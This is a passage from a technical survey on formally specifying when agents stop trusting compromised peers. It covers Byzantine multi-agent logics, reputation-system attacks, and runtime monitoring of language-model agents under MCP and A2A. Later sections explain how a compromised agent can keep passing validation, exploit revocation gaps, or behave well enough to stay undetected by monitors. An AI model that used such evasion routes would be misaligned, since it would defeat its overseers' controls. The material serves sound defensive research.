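Each agent added to F lowers the threshold for the next, so Schlögl and Schmid compute F in rounds. Their algorithm starts with the agents that i has caught directly or that have reported themselves, adds every agent with enough accusers to meet the current threshold, and repeats until a round adds nobody. It always terminates, but the bound on the number of sets of chains it may have to examine is exponential in the number of messages received.

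### Four agents, at most one of them faulty

Agents a, b, c and d work together, and f = 1. The table lists what agent a can believe in several invented cases, provided that a is correct. Unless otherwise noted, each accuser has its own evidence.

| What a has received | What a can believe |
|---|---|
| b accuses d | b or d is faulty, and c is correct |
| b accuses d, and d accuses b | b or d is faulty, and c is correct |
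| b accuses d, and c passes on b's accusation | b or d is faulty, and c is correct |
| b and c both accuse d | d is faulty, and b and c are correct |
| d sends a message that its protocol never permits | d is faulty, and b and c are correct |
| b accuses d, and c accuses b | b is faulty, and c and d are correct |

In the third case, agent a has two chains, (b) and (c, b), but both contain b, so they count as one. In the fourth case, the chains share no agent, and there are more than f − |F| = 1 of them. Once d is in F, the threshold falls to zero, so agent a needs only one report from b or c to believe any other claim.

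The last case shows that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Each accused agent has only one accuser, so the algorithm leaves F empty, yet b must be faulty. If b were correct, its accusation against d would be true, and d would be faulty. Since f = 1, c would then be correct and its accusation against b would be true, contradicting the assumption that b is correct.

In every case a comes to believe that some agent is *correct*. This is consistent with the asymmetry because the number of faults is bounded, so once a has narrowed the only permitted fault down to b or d, none is left for c. With f = 1, a even knows that c is correct, because a fault in a itself would also use up the bound. With f = 2 or more, a cannot know this, because the runs that fit its history always include one in which a is in the vat and c has silently failed. It can still believe that c is correct,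 but only if its evidence places all f faults in agents other than c.

Four is also the smallest number of agents for which accusations alone can reliably settle whether an agent is faulty when f = 1. The faulty agents may say nothing, so the f + 1 accusers may all have to come from the other correct agents. There are at least n − f − 1 of these, which is enough if n ≥ 2f + 2.

Even then, each accuser needs its own evidence. Suppose d sends its forbidden message only to b. Agent b then believes that d is faulty and stops relying on it, but a and c have only b's report. Forwarding the message does not help, because b could have invented it. The revocation formula requires *every* agent to stop trusting d, but two of the three honest agents may not. Signatures like those in PeerReview would solve this, since a and c could then check d's message for themselves.

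Without signatures, it takes a special protocol to get all the honest agents to act together. Rincon Galeana and Schmid study such protocols under the name "firing rebels with relay", in which some agents observe an event START and the correct agents have to respond with an action FIRE. If START stands for evidence against d, and FIRE for dropping d, their three conditions come close to the general requirement:

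- If sufficiently many agents have the evidence, all correct agents eventually drop d.
- No correct agent drops d unless some correct agent has the evidence.
- If one correct agent drops d, all correct agents eventually do.

"Sufficiently many" must mean more than one here, because a faulty b could claim to have seen the same forbidden message. So a fault that only one honest agent has observed still leads to no common action.

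### Permanent faults and repair

In this model, faulty_k means that a fault has happened to k at some time, so once it is true, it stays true. It corresponds to O comp(k) in the general requirement, so a correct agent's belief in faulty_k satisfies accuracy. Completeness fails because a Byzantine agent can imitate a correct one indefinitely. Schlögl and Schmid also prove that if a fact is permanent, so is any agent's belief in it. An agent that revokes trust because it believes faulty_k will therefore always have grounds for doing so, which suits the permanent form of revocation, F G ¬trust(i,k).

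This permanence also rules out readmission. After engineers wipe and reinstall k, faulty_k is still true, and no later evidence can make it false. The bound f must also cover every agent that has *ever* failed, so a system that runs for years may exceed it even if only one agent is malfunctioning at a time.

*A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) presents a logic in which faulty agents can become correct again. It is motivated by the fact that outvoting faulty agents works only while at most f agents are faulty. Firing rebels with relay, for example, requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total. Some critical systems therefore also diagnose faulty agents, repair them and return them to service.

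The logic represents a repair as an update to the whole model. Each agent a has an update formula, and after the update a is correct in exactly those situations where the formula was true before. In the examples below, ¬H_a ⊥ means that a was already correct, and including it in the formula ensures that a correct agent stays correct after the repair.

| Update formula for a | Who must have diagnosed a | Feasible with Byzantine agents |
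|---|---|---|
| ¬H_a ⊥ ∨ K_b H_a ⊥ | b knows that a is faulty | Generally not |
| ¬H_a ⊥ ∨ K_a H_a ⊥ | a knows that it is faulty | Yes |
| ¬H_a ⊥ ∨ B_b H_a ⊥ | b believes that a is faulty | Yes |
| ¬H_a ⊥ ∨ B_{≥f+1} H_a ⊥ | At least f + 1 agents believe that a is faulty | Yes |

The last formula comes with a guarantee that if at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 agents believe that a is one of them, then a is faulty, because at least one of the believers is correct. Repairing a leaves at most f − 1 faulty agents. The bound now limits how many agents are faulty at once, so after each repair another fault can occur without exceeding the bound.

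### What an agent must know before readmitting another

After the update, a is correct exactly where its formula was true before, so b can know that the repaired a is correct only if b knows both that the formula was true and that the repair took place. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each hold a private bit. Agent a is correct only if both bits are 0, and the repair fixes a whenever b's bit is 1. Suppose a's bit is 0 and b's is 1. Before the repair, b knows that a is faulty. If the repair is public, b then knows that a is correct, because a is correct whichever bit it holds. If b is unsure whether the repair ran, it no longer knows whether a is correct, although a is correct and knows it. This small model contains no vats, so b can have knowledge here, but in the full Byzantine setting b could at best believe that a is correct.

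Agent a's own announcement that it has been repaired is of no use to b, because the content of the message is a hope, which is true even if a is still compromised. Agent b can therefore believe any agent that says it is faulty, but a claim of recovery needs independent confirmation. This could come from f + 1 other agents, or from a central repair unit that everyone has reason to rely on.

A repaired agent may still have false memories, so Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat state recovery as a separate step, which brings a's local state back into line with the rest of the system. Agent a can replace its state with a version that a majority of agents agree on, return to a saved checkpoint, or replay logged messages. Each method depends on information from other agents, so before readmitting a, b also needs grounds to believe that this information was sound. In the readmission formula of the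 general requirement, cleared(a) should cover the recovered state as well as the repair.

The logic specifies what a repair is meant to achieve, but verifying the protocol that carries it out requires other methods. After the update, agent a is correct by definition, so the logic will not reveal an intruder that has survived the reset.

### What trust can rest on

If a designer tightened the gate so that i may rely on a only if i *knows* that a is correct, then with f ≥ 2 no agent could ever rely on any agent, including itself. Requiring only belief would help very little, because i can believe that a is correct only once i has evidence that all f faults lie with agents other than a, so a system in which nothing had ever gone wrong would never permit any trust.

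Byzantine protocols get around this by having agents rely on claims instead of on each other. Agent i acts on a claim once f + 1 separate agents have confirmed it, without having to decide which of them are honest. Schlögl and Schmid extend this count to larger groups of witnesses. If i hears of an event through at least k + f − |F| separate chains, it may believe that at least k agents that are correct and will remain correct believe the event took place. With f = 1 and no agent yet identified as faulty, three reports guarantee two such agents, although i may be unable to name either of them.

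All of this depends on the bound f, which the agents cannot verify from their own histories. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that if more than f agents fail, typically no property of the system is guaranteed. Schlögl and Schmid prove that a correct agent never believes more than f agents to be faulty, so if an agent's list of faulty agents is longer than that, either the agent itself is faulty or the bound was wrong. But the lists won't reveal that too many agents are compromised while those agents all behave well. "At most one in four" is a reasonable bound if the agents fail independently, but not if all four run the same program, because an attacker who can take over one can probably take over the rest.

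Where no bound on the number of Byzantine agents is credible, trust has to rest on evidence that does not depend on the agents telling the truth, such as the signed logs of PeerReview, and somebody honest still has to check those logs.

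## Trust operators and reputation systems: how withdrawal of trust is specified and attacked

Many open networks have no credible bound on the number of compromised members and no logs that anyone can audit, so members decide whom to rely on from their own dealings and others' reports. Researchers have formalized this kind of trust in temporal logic in two ways. One adds a trust operator to the logic, so that "i trusts j" is a formula whose truth depends on the model. The other computes a score from ratings and uses formulas that compare it with a threshold.

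### Trust as an operator

*Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, extends the branching-time logic CTL to a logic called BT. Each agent i stores one value for every agent j, and the modeller decides what the values mean. The formula T(i,j,φ), "i trusts j to bring about φ", is true at a state s if φ is true at every other state that the system can reach from s and where i's value for j is the same as at s. The group operators change the set of states where φ must be true.

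| Formula | Reading | Relevant states |
|---|---|---|
| T(i,j,φ) | i trusts j | i's entry for j is the same |
| ET(G,j,φ) | everyone in G trusts j | at least one member's entry for j is the same |
| DT(G,j,φ) | G has distributed trust in j | every member's entry for j is the same |
| PT(i,j,φ) | i has propagated trust in j | a chain of agents from i to j leads there |

Distributed trust works like distributed knowledge. If one member of a group trusts j to bring about φ, and another trusts j to bring about "if φ then ψ", the group has distributed trust in j to bring about ψ.

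Since BT extends CTL, "i stops trusting j for good after a violation" takes the branching form:

AG(viol(j) → AF AG ¬T(i,j,φ))

Replacing T with DT specifies withdrawal of trust by a whole group. One member's trust is sufficient for distributed trust, so ¬DT(G,j,φ) means that every member has withdrawn. Replacing T with ET would be too weak, because ¬ET(G,j,φ) is true as soon as a single member has stopped trusting j.

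Drawel and colleagues list T(i,k,T(k,j,φ)) → PT(i,j,φ) as valid, but it doesn't follow from their definition of propagated trust (PT), which is meant to capture trust through intermediaries. If it were valid, i's trust in j could survive through k after i itself had withdrawn it, and revocation would have to rule out PT as well as T. The definition requires φ to be true wherever every chain of agents leads, while the left-hand side covers only the chain through k. Suppose i's entry for k changes at the next step and never changes back. No state is then relevant to i's trust in k, so i trusts k about everything, but a chain through another agent may still lead to a state where φ is false.

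### Can the operator respond to evidence?

T(i,j,φ) can be true at one state and false at a later one, but its truth depends on possible futures, and past conduct affects it only through the entries. BT has no rule for how a violation should change an entry, so the modeller has to write one into the system, and an obvious choice of rule can fail.

In an example with a buyer i and a seller j, φ is EF deliver, meaning "delivery is still possible". From the state "idle", the seller either delivers, after which the system returns to idle, or cheats, which moves the system permanently to "breach". The buyer's entry for the seller is "good" in the idle and delivery states and "bad" in breach.

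In idle, the only other relevant state is the one in which the seller delivers, so the buyer trusts the seller. Breach may come next, but it isn't relevant because the entry is different there. In breach, no other state has the entry "bad", so T(i,j,EF deliver) is vacuously true although no delivery can ever follow. The revocation formula therefore fails even though the buyer has recorded the violation and no trade can take place. If breach instead consists of two alternating states, each is relevant at the other and EF deliver is false at both, so the revocation formula holds, although the seller's conduct is the same in both models.

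Trust in BT can vary along a run, but the model fixes in advance how it varies. Drawel and colleagues leave changes in agents' behaviour, and their effect on group trust, to future work on run-time verification.

*Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time* (Drawel, Bentahar and Qu, 2020) adds a degree of trust, defined as the share of relevant states at which φ is true. This share depends on how the modeller divides the system into states, because splitting one bad state into three lowers it. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) instead treats trust as a probabilistic belief that changes with the history of events. The drawback is that no algorithm can check every formula of its logic on every system, though the paper identifies restricted versions for which checking is possible.

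Checking BT formulas is comparatively easy because they translate into CTL. The translation inserts an extra state between each relevant pair of states and gives it two labels, α_ij, which identifies the two agents, and χ, which marks the state as artificial. T(i,j,φ) then becomes AX(α_ij → AX φ), meaning that φ is true in every successor of every next state labelled α_ij. The ordinary temporal operators gain the condition ¬χ so that they ignore the extra states. As printed, the labels for group trust include j but not the group, which would mix up different groups. Adding the group's name to the label solves this.

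The translated model is less than three times the size of the original, so checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Drawel and colleagues tested the method on an ordering protocol for buyers and sellers, using the model checker NuSMV. A check took 0.4 seconds with 33 agents and about 2.4 × 10^8 states, and half an hour with 66 agents and about 2.4 × 10^15 states. The graded version scaled less well on a healthcare protocol, where a check with 30 agents and two million states took 16 hours.

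### Trust as a number

Where trust is a score, exclusion follows from counting. Steghöfer, Nafz and colleagues (2010), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Trusted Communities*, study a desktop grid, in which computers process work for one another. An agent's fitness f is a weighted count of the good experiences others have had with it, minus a weighted count of the bad ones, and agents prefer to send work to those with high fitness. For a free rider, which refuses every request, the specification is:

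G(f′ ≤ f ∧ F(f′ < f))

Here f′ is the fitness after the current step. The formula requires fitness never to rise and to keep falling forever. Taken literally, it fails once exclusion succeeds, because an agent that nobody asks for help collects no more bad ratings. F G ¬rely(i,a) would express the goal directly. Steghöfer and colleagues consider the same argument valid in principle for "egoistic" agents, which accept work but only sometimes deliver it. They add that these deliveries keep an egoist's fitness from falling steadily, so the formula as written is too strict for them.

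*A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) separates the agents' behaviour from the method of scoring. After dealing with agent J, agent I may record a rating. The trust model, which can be any formula the designer chooses, turns the ratings so far into a number t_IJ, and agent I has a threshold th_I. The designer sorts actions into classes, so that agent I can perform some actions towards J, such as requesting a service, only if t_IJ ≥ th_I, and others, such as refusing one, only if t_IJ < th_I. For actions of the first class, the gate in the general requirement therefore holds by construction.

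Formulas in the accompanying logic, TTL, can contain the test t_IJ ≥ k or a test on the ratings themselves, such as how many negative ratings J has received. If the ratings are honest, an agent's past conduct determines whether others trust it, unlike in BT.

One model that fits this framework is RFSN, a reputation system for sensor networks. With g good and b bad experiences and no reports from others, its score is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). Suppose I's threshold is 0.4 and J first cooperates, then refuses every request:

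| J's record | g | b | Score | Does I still send requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings yet | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | yes |
| Three services delivered | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | yes |
| First refusal | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | yes |
| Fifth refusal | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | yes |
| Sixth refusal | 3 | 6 | 0.36 | no |

If J had refused the first request, its score would have dropped to 0.33 and I would have excluded it at once. Its three good deeds allowed it five more refusals.

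### Which assumption each attack breaks

Under the permanent form of revocation, O comp(a) stays true after a violation, whatever the agent does later. With a score, later good behaviour can offset a violation, and an on-off attacker exploits this by alternating between good and bad behaviour. If J repeatedly delivers twice and then refuses three times, its score after n rounds is (2n + 1)/(5n + 2). This is always above 0.4, so J can refuse 60% of all requests forever without losing I's trust.

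Some systems reduce the weight of old ratings to prevent an agent from relying on good behavior from long ago. But if ratings fade simply because time passes, bad ones fade too. If ratings lose a tenth of their weight at each step, the newcomer with a score of 0.33 is back above 0.4 after seven steps without having done anything to earn it.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many false identities, which breaks the assumption that witnesses are independent. Limiting each rater to one vote prevents repeated ratings from a single identity, but the attacker can still submit the same rating under a hundred names. The rule that f + 1 separate accusers are enough to justify a belief when some agents are Byzantine also fails if one attacker can pose as f + 1 agents.

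White-washing violates the assumption that an agent keeps the same identity. In the example above, J leaves after the sixth refusal and rejoins as J2, with no ratings and a score of 0.50. The revocation formula holds because trust in J has ended for good, but agent I now relies on the same attacker under another name, a problem that no formula about J alone can express.

An exposed attacker benefits from rejoining under a new name only if strangers have a better score than the attacker does. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file sharing, gives zero direct trust both to strangers and to agents with more bad ratings than good ones, so these agents gain nothing by changing names. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they also start from zero.

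Aldini notes that the actions for joining and leaving groups are useful for modelling false identities and re-entry, but the published checks cover only false ratings, collusion and on-off behaviour. Each model also has a finite, fixed set of agents, so the modeller must list in advance every name an attacker might use.

### What the model checker found

In *Design and Verification of Trusted Collective Adaptive Systems*, Aldini adds a general attacker that can join any group containing its victim and submit any rating. A trust model is secure if the system's visible behaviour is the same with and without this attacker. If the attacker can submit only negative ratings, the attack is called bad-mouthing, and if it can submit only positive ones, ballot stuffing.

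Aldini used NuSMV to compare RFSN with the Robust Reputation System (RRS) in a small network where two requesters ask a forwarder to pass messages to a recipient. Agents using RFSN ignore negative reports from others that would put an agent below the threshold. Agents using RRS accept both positive and negative reports if they trust the reporter or if the report is close to their own opinion. The two systems are indistinguishable when no agent misbehaves. The table uses a threshold of 0.4 for RFSN and the equivalent for RRS.

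| Attack | RFSN | RRS |
|---|---|---|
| One requester falsely accuses an honest forwarder | No effect | The other requester may exclude the forwarder before dealing with it |
| The forwarder refuses every request | Exclusion after one request at most | Exclusion after one request at most |
| The same, while an accomplice praises the forwarder | Distrust only after 14 requests, and not permanent | Permanent distrust after 8 requests |

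The false accusation works against RRS because a requester initially trusts every reporter. A very negative report that arrives before the first direct contact can be enough to exclude the forwarder. RFSN avoids this by ignoring accusations, but false praise can then keep a bad forwarder in use longer.

The forwarder doesn't need an accomplice. It can serve one requester well and refuse the other. The first requester then praises it honestly, so there is no reason to punish the praise. Aldini also found an on-off strategy in which the forwarder is trusted infinitely often while refusing infinitely many requests, and reports that a threshold above 0.5 prevents this. But a newcomer's score is 0.5, so under such a threshold nobody would send the first request unless the designer had supplied some ratings in advance.

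These results are exact for the models checked, which had only four agents and ratings that did not decay. The formula for lasting exclusion, EF ¬EF(request), is weaker than revocation because it requires only that the system *can* reach a state from which no request is possible. Guaranteed revocation would require every run with a violation to reach such a state.

A third system, Trust-Incentive Service Management, divides agents into clubs. An agent's reputation within its own club is 1 − λ^q after q good ratings, but a single bad rating permanently reduces it to zero. This defeats the on-off strategy, but the model checker confirmed that one false rating from a fellow member can also permanently end all trust from the other club.

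False praise also works there. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3, a provider that has served one customer in each club scores 0.29, so it gets no service from the other club. One invented good rating from a fellow member raises the score to 0.5.

### Making accusation costly

If agents can make accusations without penalty, a compromised agent can use them to remove honest ones. Waiting for several accusers to agree takes time, and in a sparse mobile network there may not be enough of them. Earlier researchers therefore proposed "suicide", in which an agent that accuses another gives up its own standing as well as removing the accused's. A single agent can then act immediately, but if an honest agent mistakenly accuses another honest agent, both are removed.

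Chen, Patankar and colleagues, in *Zigzag* (2013), soften this to partial mutual revocation for military ad hoc networks, in which mobile nodes relay one another's packets. Trust ranges from 0 to 1, and an accusation changes both scores:

T′_accuser = T_accuser · (1 − β · T_accused)

T′_accused = T_accused · (1 − β · T_accuser)

The accuser and the accused each lose the same amount of trust, β · T_accuser · T_accused, where β, between 0 and 1, sets how severe the accusation is. With β = 0.5, if a node with a score of 0.8 accuses another with the same score, each drops to 0.48. An accuser with a score of 0.1 would lower the same target's score only to 0.76, so a node with little trust left can do little harm by accusing others.

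A trusted authority, such as a commander, periodically reviews the accusations. If it upholds one, the accuser recovers its loss and receives a bonus of γ times what the accused lost, while the accused stays at its reduced score. If it rejects the accusation, only the accused recovers its loss. The authority also permanently revokes any node whose score is below a set limit. Chen and colleagues cap γ at 1 so that two accomplices can't build up trust by accusing each other.

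Honest nodes gain from accurate accusations only if the authority is reliable enough. If it upholds a true accusation with probability q, the accuser's expected gain is positive when γq > 1 − q. With γ = 1, q must exceed 50%, but with γ = 0.1, a value used in part of the analysis, q must exceed about 91%.

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested their scheme against an earlier one with complete mutual revocation. They simulated 100 moving nodes, 20 of them malicious, and averaged the results of 20 runs. Each node's intrusion detector had false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, and the authority, which reviewed accusations every 100 time units, misjudged 20% of cases.

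- *Speed:* After three reviews, the malicious nodes' average trust was almost 0 under complete revocation and 0.05 under the partial scheme. Since 0.05 was the limit below which a node counted as revoked, the two were about equally fast.
- *Accuracy:* Honest nodes kept far more trust under the partial scheme, because each false alarm did less damage. A larger β made revocation faster but less accurate.
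- *Resistance to abuse:* In separate simulations without movement, malicious nodes accused honest ones, either each choosing its own victim or all attacking the same one. Coordinated attackers brought down many honest nodes in the first few rounds. The reviews then restored the victims' trust, while the attackers' own trust fell towards zero.

The attackers in the comparison are easy to catch because they drop every packet by default. In their own analysis, Chen and colleagues find that an attacker does the most damage over time by dropping only about 20% of packets. The authority judges less accurately when misbehaviour is infrequent, so honest accusers are also more likely to lose trust after a correct accusation. How the two schemes compare against an attacker that drops fewer packets remains an open question.

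Resistance to abuse also depends on stable identity. In the analysis, every node starts with a trust of 0.8. If an attacker could rejoin under a new name with that score, it could keep making damaging accusations no matter how many of its old names the authority had revoked.

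## Language-model agents: rules checked at design time and at run time

Reputation systems use a score to decide whether one agent may rely on another. For agents built on language models, researchers have also written fixed rules about which calls an agent may make, and when. Two open standards define such calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets an agent find another agent and hand it a task, even one run by a different firm. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, stress that trust differs between the two protocols. An application controls the MCP tools it uses, whereas an A2A agent is an independent peer that hides its reasoning, memory and tools by design. A client therefore can't observe what a remote agent does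 with a task, which makes comp(a) especially hard to establish.

### The host agent and its parts

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a system that uses both protocols. In its running example, a user asks a "host agent" to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. The host splits the request into sub-tasks. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment through a bank's tool.

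The host has four main parts. A core built around a language model works out what the user wants. A registry lists the available agents and tools (the paper's "external entities") and their capabilities. An orchestrator runs the sub-tasks in an order that satisfies their dependencies, and a communication layer makes the calls. A second model tracks each sub-task through eleven states, from "created" to "completed", "canceled" or "error".

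The current version of the paper states 30 properties in temporal logic, 16 for the host (17 in the first version) and 14 for sub-tasks. One liveness property, for example, requires that every request eventually receives a response. Allegrini and colleagues report no model-checking run and leave deriving models from real code to future work.

Running a model checker would have been useful, because some formulas in the first version don't work as intended. One rule lets a sub-task enter "dispatching" only from "ready". Another requires a sub-task in "retry scheduled" to enter "dispatching" at the next step if the retry policy permits. No system that ever makes a permitted retry can satisfy both rules, and a model checker would report the conflict at once. The checker would not catch a misplaced bracket in the rule that the host may call a sub-task only when all of that sub-task's dependencies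 have finished. As printed, the formula restricts only a host that calls the sub-task at every step forever, so practically any system passes.

### From validation to non-invocation

The property closest to the gate in the general requirement is HP9:

AG(invoke(e) → VM(e))

Here invoke(e) means that the communication layer calls entity e, with any protocol and any content. VM(e) means that e has passed validation, which includes checks of its data formats and assessments of its behaviour. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly.

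The words "has passed" allow the host to satisfy HP9 even when it calls a compromised agent. Suppose the data agent passes validation on Monday and an attacker takes it over on Wednesday. The module's verdict was correct when given, and the agent still "has passed" validation, so the host can keep calling it indefinitely without violating HP9. The paper's English version of HP9 also requires "a minimum status of reliability", but the formula has no term for this.

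One could read the assumption of a correct module more generously, so that VM(e) always reflects e's present condition. HP9 would then exclude a compromised entity immediately, but only because the assumption had already solved the problem of detection. It is clearer to state the missing requirement separately:

AG(comp(e) → AF AG ¬VM(e))

After a compromise, every path must reach a point from which e never counts as validated again. Together with HP9, this withdrawal rule implies

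AG(comp(e) → AF AG ¬invoke(e))

so the host eventually stops calling a compromised entity for good. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any reachable state in which e is compromised, and any path that starts there.
2. By the withdrawal rule, the path reaches a state t such that VM(e) is false at t and at every state the system can reach from t.
3. All these states are reachable from the system's initial state, so HP9 applies to them. If the host called e in one of them, VM(e) would be true there, which contradicts step 2.
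4. The host therefore never calls e at t or afterwards, on any continuation. Since the path in step 1 was arbitrary, every path reaches such a state.

This proof relies little on HP9. The withdrawal rule combines two requirements, which can be separated by writing det(V,e) for the validation module V's verdict against e. The first, AG(comp(e) → AF det(V,e)), is completeness, which is subject to all the problems posed by hidden faults and well-behaved attackers. The second, AG(det(V,e) → AF AG ¬VM(e)), is revocation, which a model checker can test on a model of the operator's own software.

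Weakening the withdrawal rule to allow readmission requires care. If VM(e) only has to become false at some point, the same argument yields AG(comp(e) → AF ¬invoke(e)), which is true of any host that pauses between two calls. A useful version has to keep VM(e) false until e passes a new check:

AG(comp(e) → AF(¬VM(e) ∧ A(¬VM(e) W cleared(e))))

By HP9, ¬invoke(e) can replace ¬VM(e) throughout, so the host also stays away from e until the check.

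The conclusion covers only new calls. If the data agent receives its sub-task before the withdrawal and answers afterwards, the host may still use the answer. Other host properties require every invoked sub-task to return a result, and the orchestrator to combine the results. The planning agent could then calculate the risk from figures supplied by an agent that the host no longer calls. Since rely(j,a) includes acting on a's output, revocation needs a second gate, AG(use(e) → VM(e)), where use(e) means that the orchestrator accepts a result from e. The "canceled" state would suit unfinished sub-tasks, but in the paper the user or an external entity cancels, not the host.

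Revocation also conflicts with the host's liveness properties. Once the orchestrator has planned the sub-tasks, the host must eventually invoke all of them, which rules out the trivial solution of validating no entities. But if the revoked data agent is the only source of market data, the host must either call it and violate HP9 or leave the sub-task undone and violate the liveness property. The specification therefore needs an exception for sub-tasks that no validated entity can perform. HP9 covers only the host's own calls, but an agent that has received a task may pass it on, in which case the revocation has to reach agents that the host never called.

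### What the protocols give a validator to check

The host model leaves open how validation works. Two analyses from 2026 examine how much evidence the protocols provide for it.

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) use the specification language TLA+ to state eleven security principles as invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. They checked five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found 33 violations among the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Their models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation found in a model this small is genuine if the model represents the protocol faithfully, but finding none proves little about larger systems. Zheng and Zhang call their findings preliminary, and they distinguish breaches of a protocol's own rules from breaches of requirements that only their framework imposes, so not all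 33 violations are bugs in the protocols.

Lotfi and colleagues study only A2A. They used language models to convert its specification into 929 formal statements and then into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the state machine for paths on which every party obeys every rule and enables every optional safeguard, yet one of the protocol's stated security goals fails. Their pipeline accepted 16 such gaps. On manual review, they confirmed 11, rejected 4 and found 1 duplicate, for a precision of 73.3%. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision and recall, follows from that figure only if recall is 100%, so it does not account for gaps the pipeline never proposed. For three of the gaps, separate formal models produced a counterexample that disappeared once the researchers added the missing safeguard.

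| Question | Zheng and Zhang | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the agent? | The rules on identity and trust are incomplete in all four protocols they compare layer by layer | An A2A agent can identify its immediate caller, but not the person or agent that started a chain of delegation |
| Can it do what it claims? | No protocol binds an agent's list of capabilities to it cryptographically | A2A agents describe their own skills, and a signature proves only who published the description |
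| Does access end? | MCP does not revoke credentials when a session closes | Information can leak through an open A2A event stream after revocation |

The second row limits what VM(e) can mean. An agent can falsely claim a skill and still pass a check of its data format and signature. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party attest to each skill for a fixed period, though they note that this would not vouch for the agent's behaviour at run time. The expiry date would still help with HP9, because VM(e) would lapse even if nobody detected the compromise, and it would stay lapsed if the compromised agent failed its next check.

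On revocation, Zheng and Zhang's own principle is narrower than the general requirement:

session_state[s] = CLOSED ⇒ credentials[s] = REVOKED

The principle requires credentials to be revoked when a session ends, so an attacker who takes over an agent can keep the session open and the credentials valid without violating it. An invariant could also cover compromise if the model counted the steps since each takeover and the invariant required the credentials to be revoked once the count reached a limit. The paper is also inconsistent about A2A, since one passage says that the protocol does not specify credential revocation and another says that it partly addresses it.

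Lotfi and colleagues include the leak after revocation in a list of gaps that they do not discuss in detail. It resembles the data agent's late answer, because a check made when a call is made does not affect a channel that is already open.

Zheng and Zhang also modelled protocols joined by a shared bridge, and 20 of 21 invariants for these combinations failed. The host agent is such a bridge, so even a host that satisfies HP9 may carry a problem from one protocol into the other.

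### What a running monitor can refute

In a design model, comp(e) is an ordinary variable. The modeller adds a step in which an adversary sets it to true, and the model checker reads it in every state. But a runtime monitor has only the events of a single run so far.

Completeness, G(comp(a) → F det(i,a)), is a liveness property, so no finite record can refute it. A finite record cannot confirm it either, because another compromise may follow and go undetected. A monitor for this formula can therefore only report "undecided".

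A deadline makes the formula refutable, because a verdict can then come too late. But to evaluate G(comp(a) → F≤d det(i,a)), the monitor still must determine when comp(a) became true. It receives only tool calls, messages and verdicts, and a compromised agent that behaves well may produce exactly the same events as a healthy one, as in a critical pair on a spacecraft.

| Formula | Can a finite log refute it? | Can a monitor read every term? |
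|---|---|---|
| G(comp(a) → F det(i,a)) | no | no |
| G(comp(a) → F≤d det(i,a)) | yes | no |
| G(det(i,a) → O comp(a)) | yes | no |
| G(det(i,a) → F G ¬trust(j,a)) | no | yes |
| G(det(i,a) → F≤d G ¬trust(j,a)) | yes | yes |
| G(invoke(e) → VM(e)) | yes | yes |

The fifth formula demands permanent distrust, but it is still refutable, because a single step at which the agent is trusted, d or more steps after the verdict, violates it. The second and third are still useful when someone else supplies the value of comp(a). A tester who has planted a compromise knows when it began, and an investigator may establish the starting time afterwards.

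Alternatively, a monitor can watch for viol(a), an observable breach of a rule by agent a. The formula G(viol(a) → F≤d det(M,a)) is refutable and readable, but easy to satisfy, since a monitor M that can read viol(a) can issue the verdict directly. The hard part is justifying the assumptions that a compromised agent will eventually break a rule and that healthy agents don't.

### ContrAgent: rules compiled into automata

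Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a monitor for observable rules of this kind. ContrAgent sits between an agent and its tools. It treats each of the agent's actions as one step of a finite trace and checks the action without a language model, using fixed tests such as whether the agent called the refund tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for the implementation.

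Each rule is a contract, which pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. The agent breaks the contract if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. ContrAgent treats both formulas as finite automata, machines that read the trace one step at a time. For the rule "no refund before a policy check", the automaton needs three states:

- It starts in "waiting" and stays there while the agent does anything other than check the policy or issue a refund.
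- A policy check moves it to "cleared", where it remains whatever the agent does.
- A refund in "waiting" moves it to "violated", which it can never leave.

Before a tool runs, ContrAgent tests the proposed call on the automaton and blocks it if it would cause a permanent violation. To save work, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after every step into what remains to be satisfied, instead of building the whole automaton. Xiao and colleagues note that this method never reports a false violation but may report a real one late.

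A rule such as "every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation" has the same problem as completeness, because no unfinished trace can violate it. ContrAgent keeps the obligation pending, reminds the agent when the session ends, and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. The end of the session serves as the deadline, so an agent that runs for months in one session needs rules with explicit deadlines. ContrAgent can enforce the tightest deadline, "the next action must be X", by rejecting every other action.

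Xiao and colleagues use four rules to show that a monitor with memory can catch violations that a check of single calls would miss, because each call would be acceptable on its own.

| Class | Rule in English | Printed formula, with tool names spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Refund only after a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |
| History | After the money-laundering check, nobody changes the file | G(aml_check → G ¬modify) |
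| Count | At most two transfers | G(count(transfer) ≤ 2) |
| Injection | After untrusted content, sending requires reconfirmation | (¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send |

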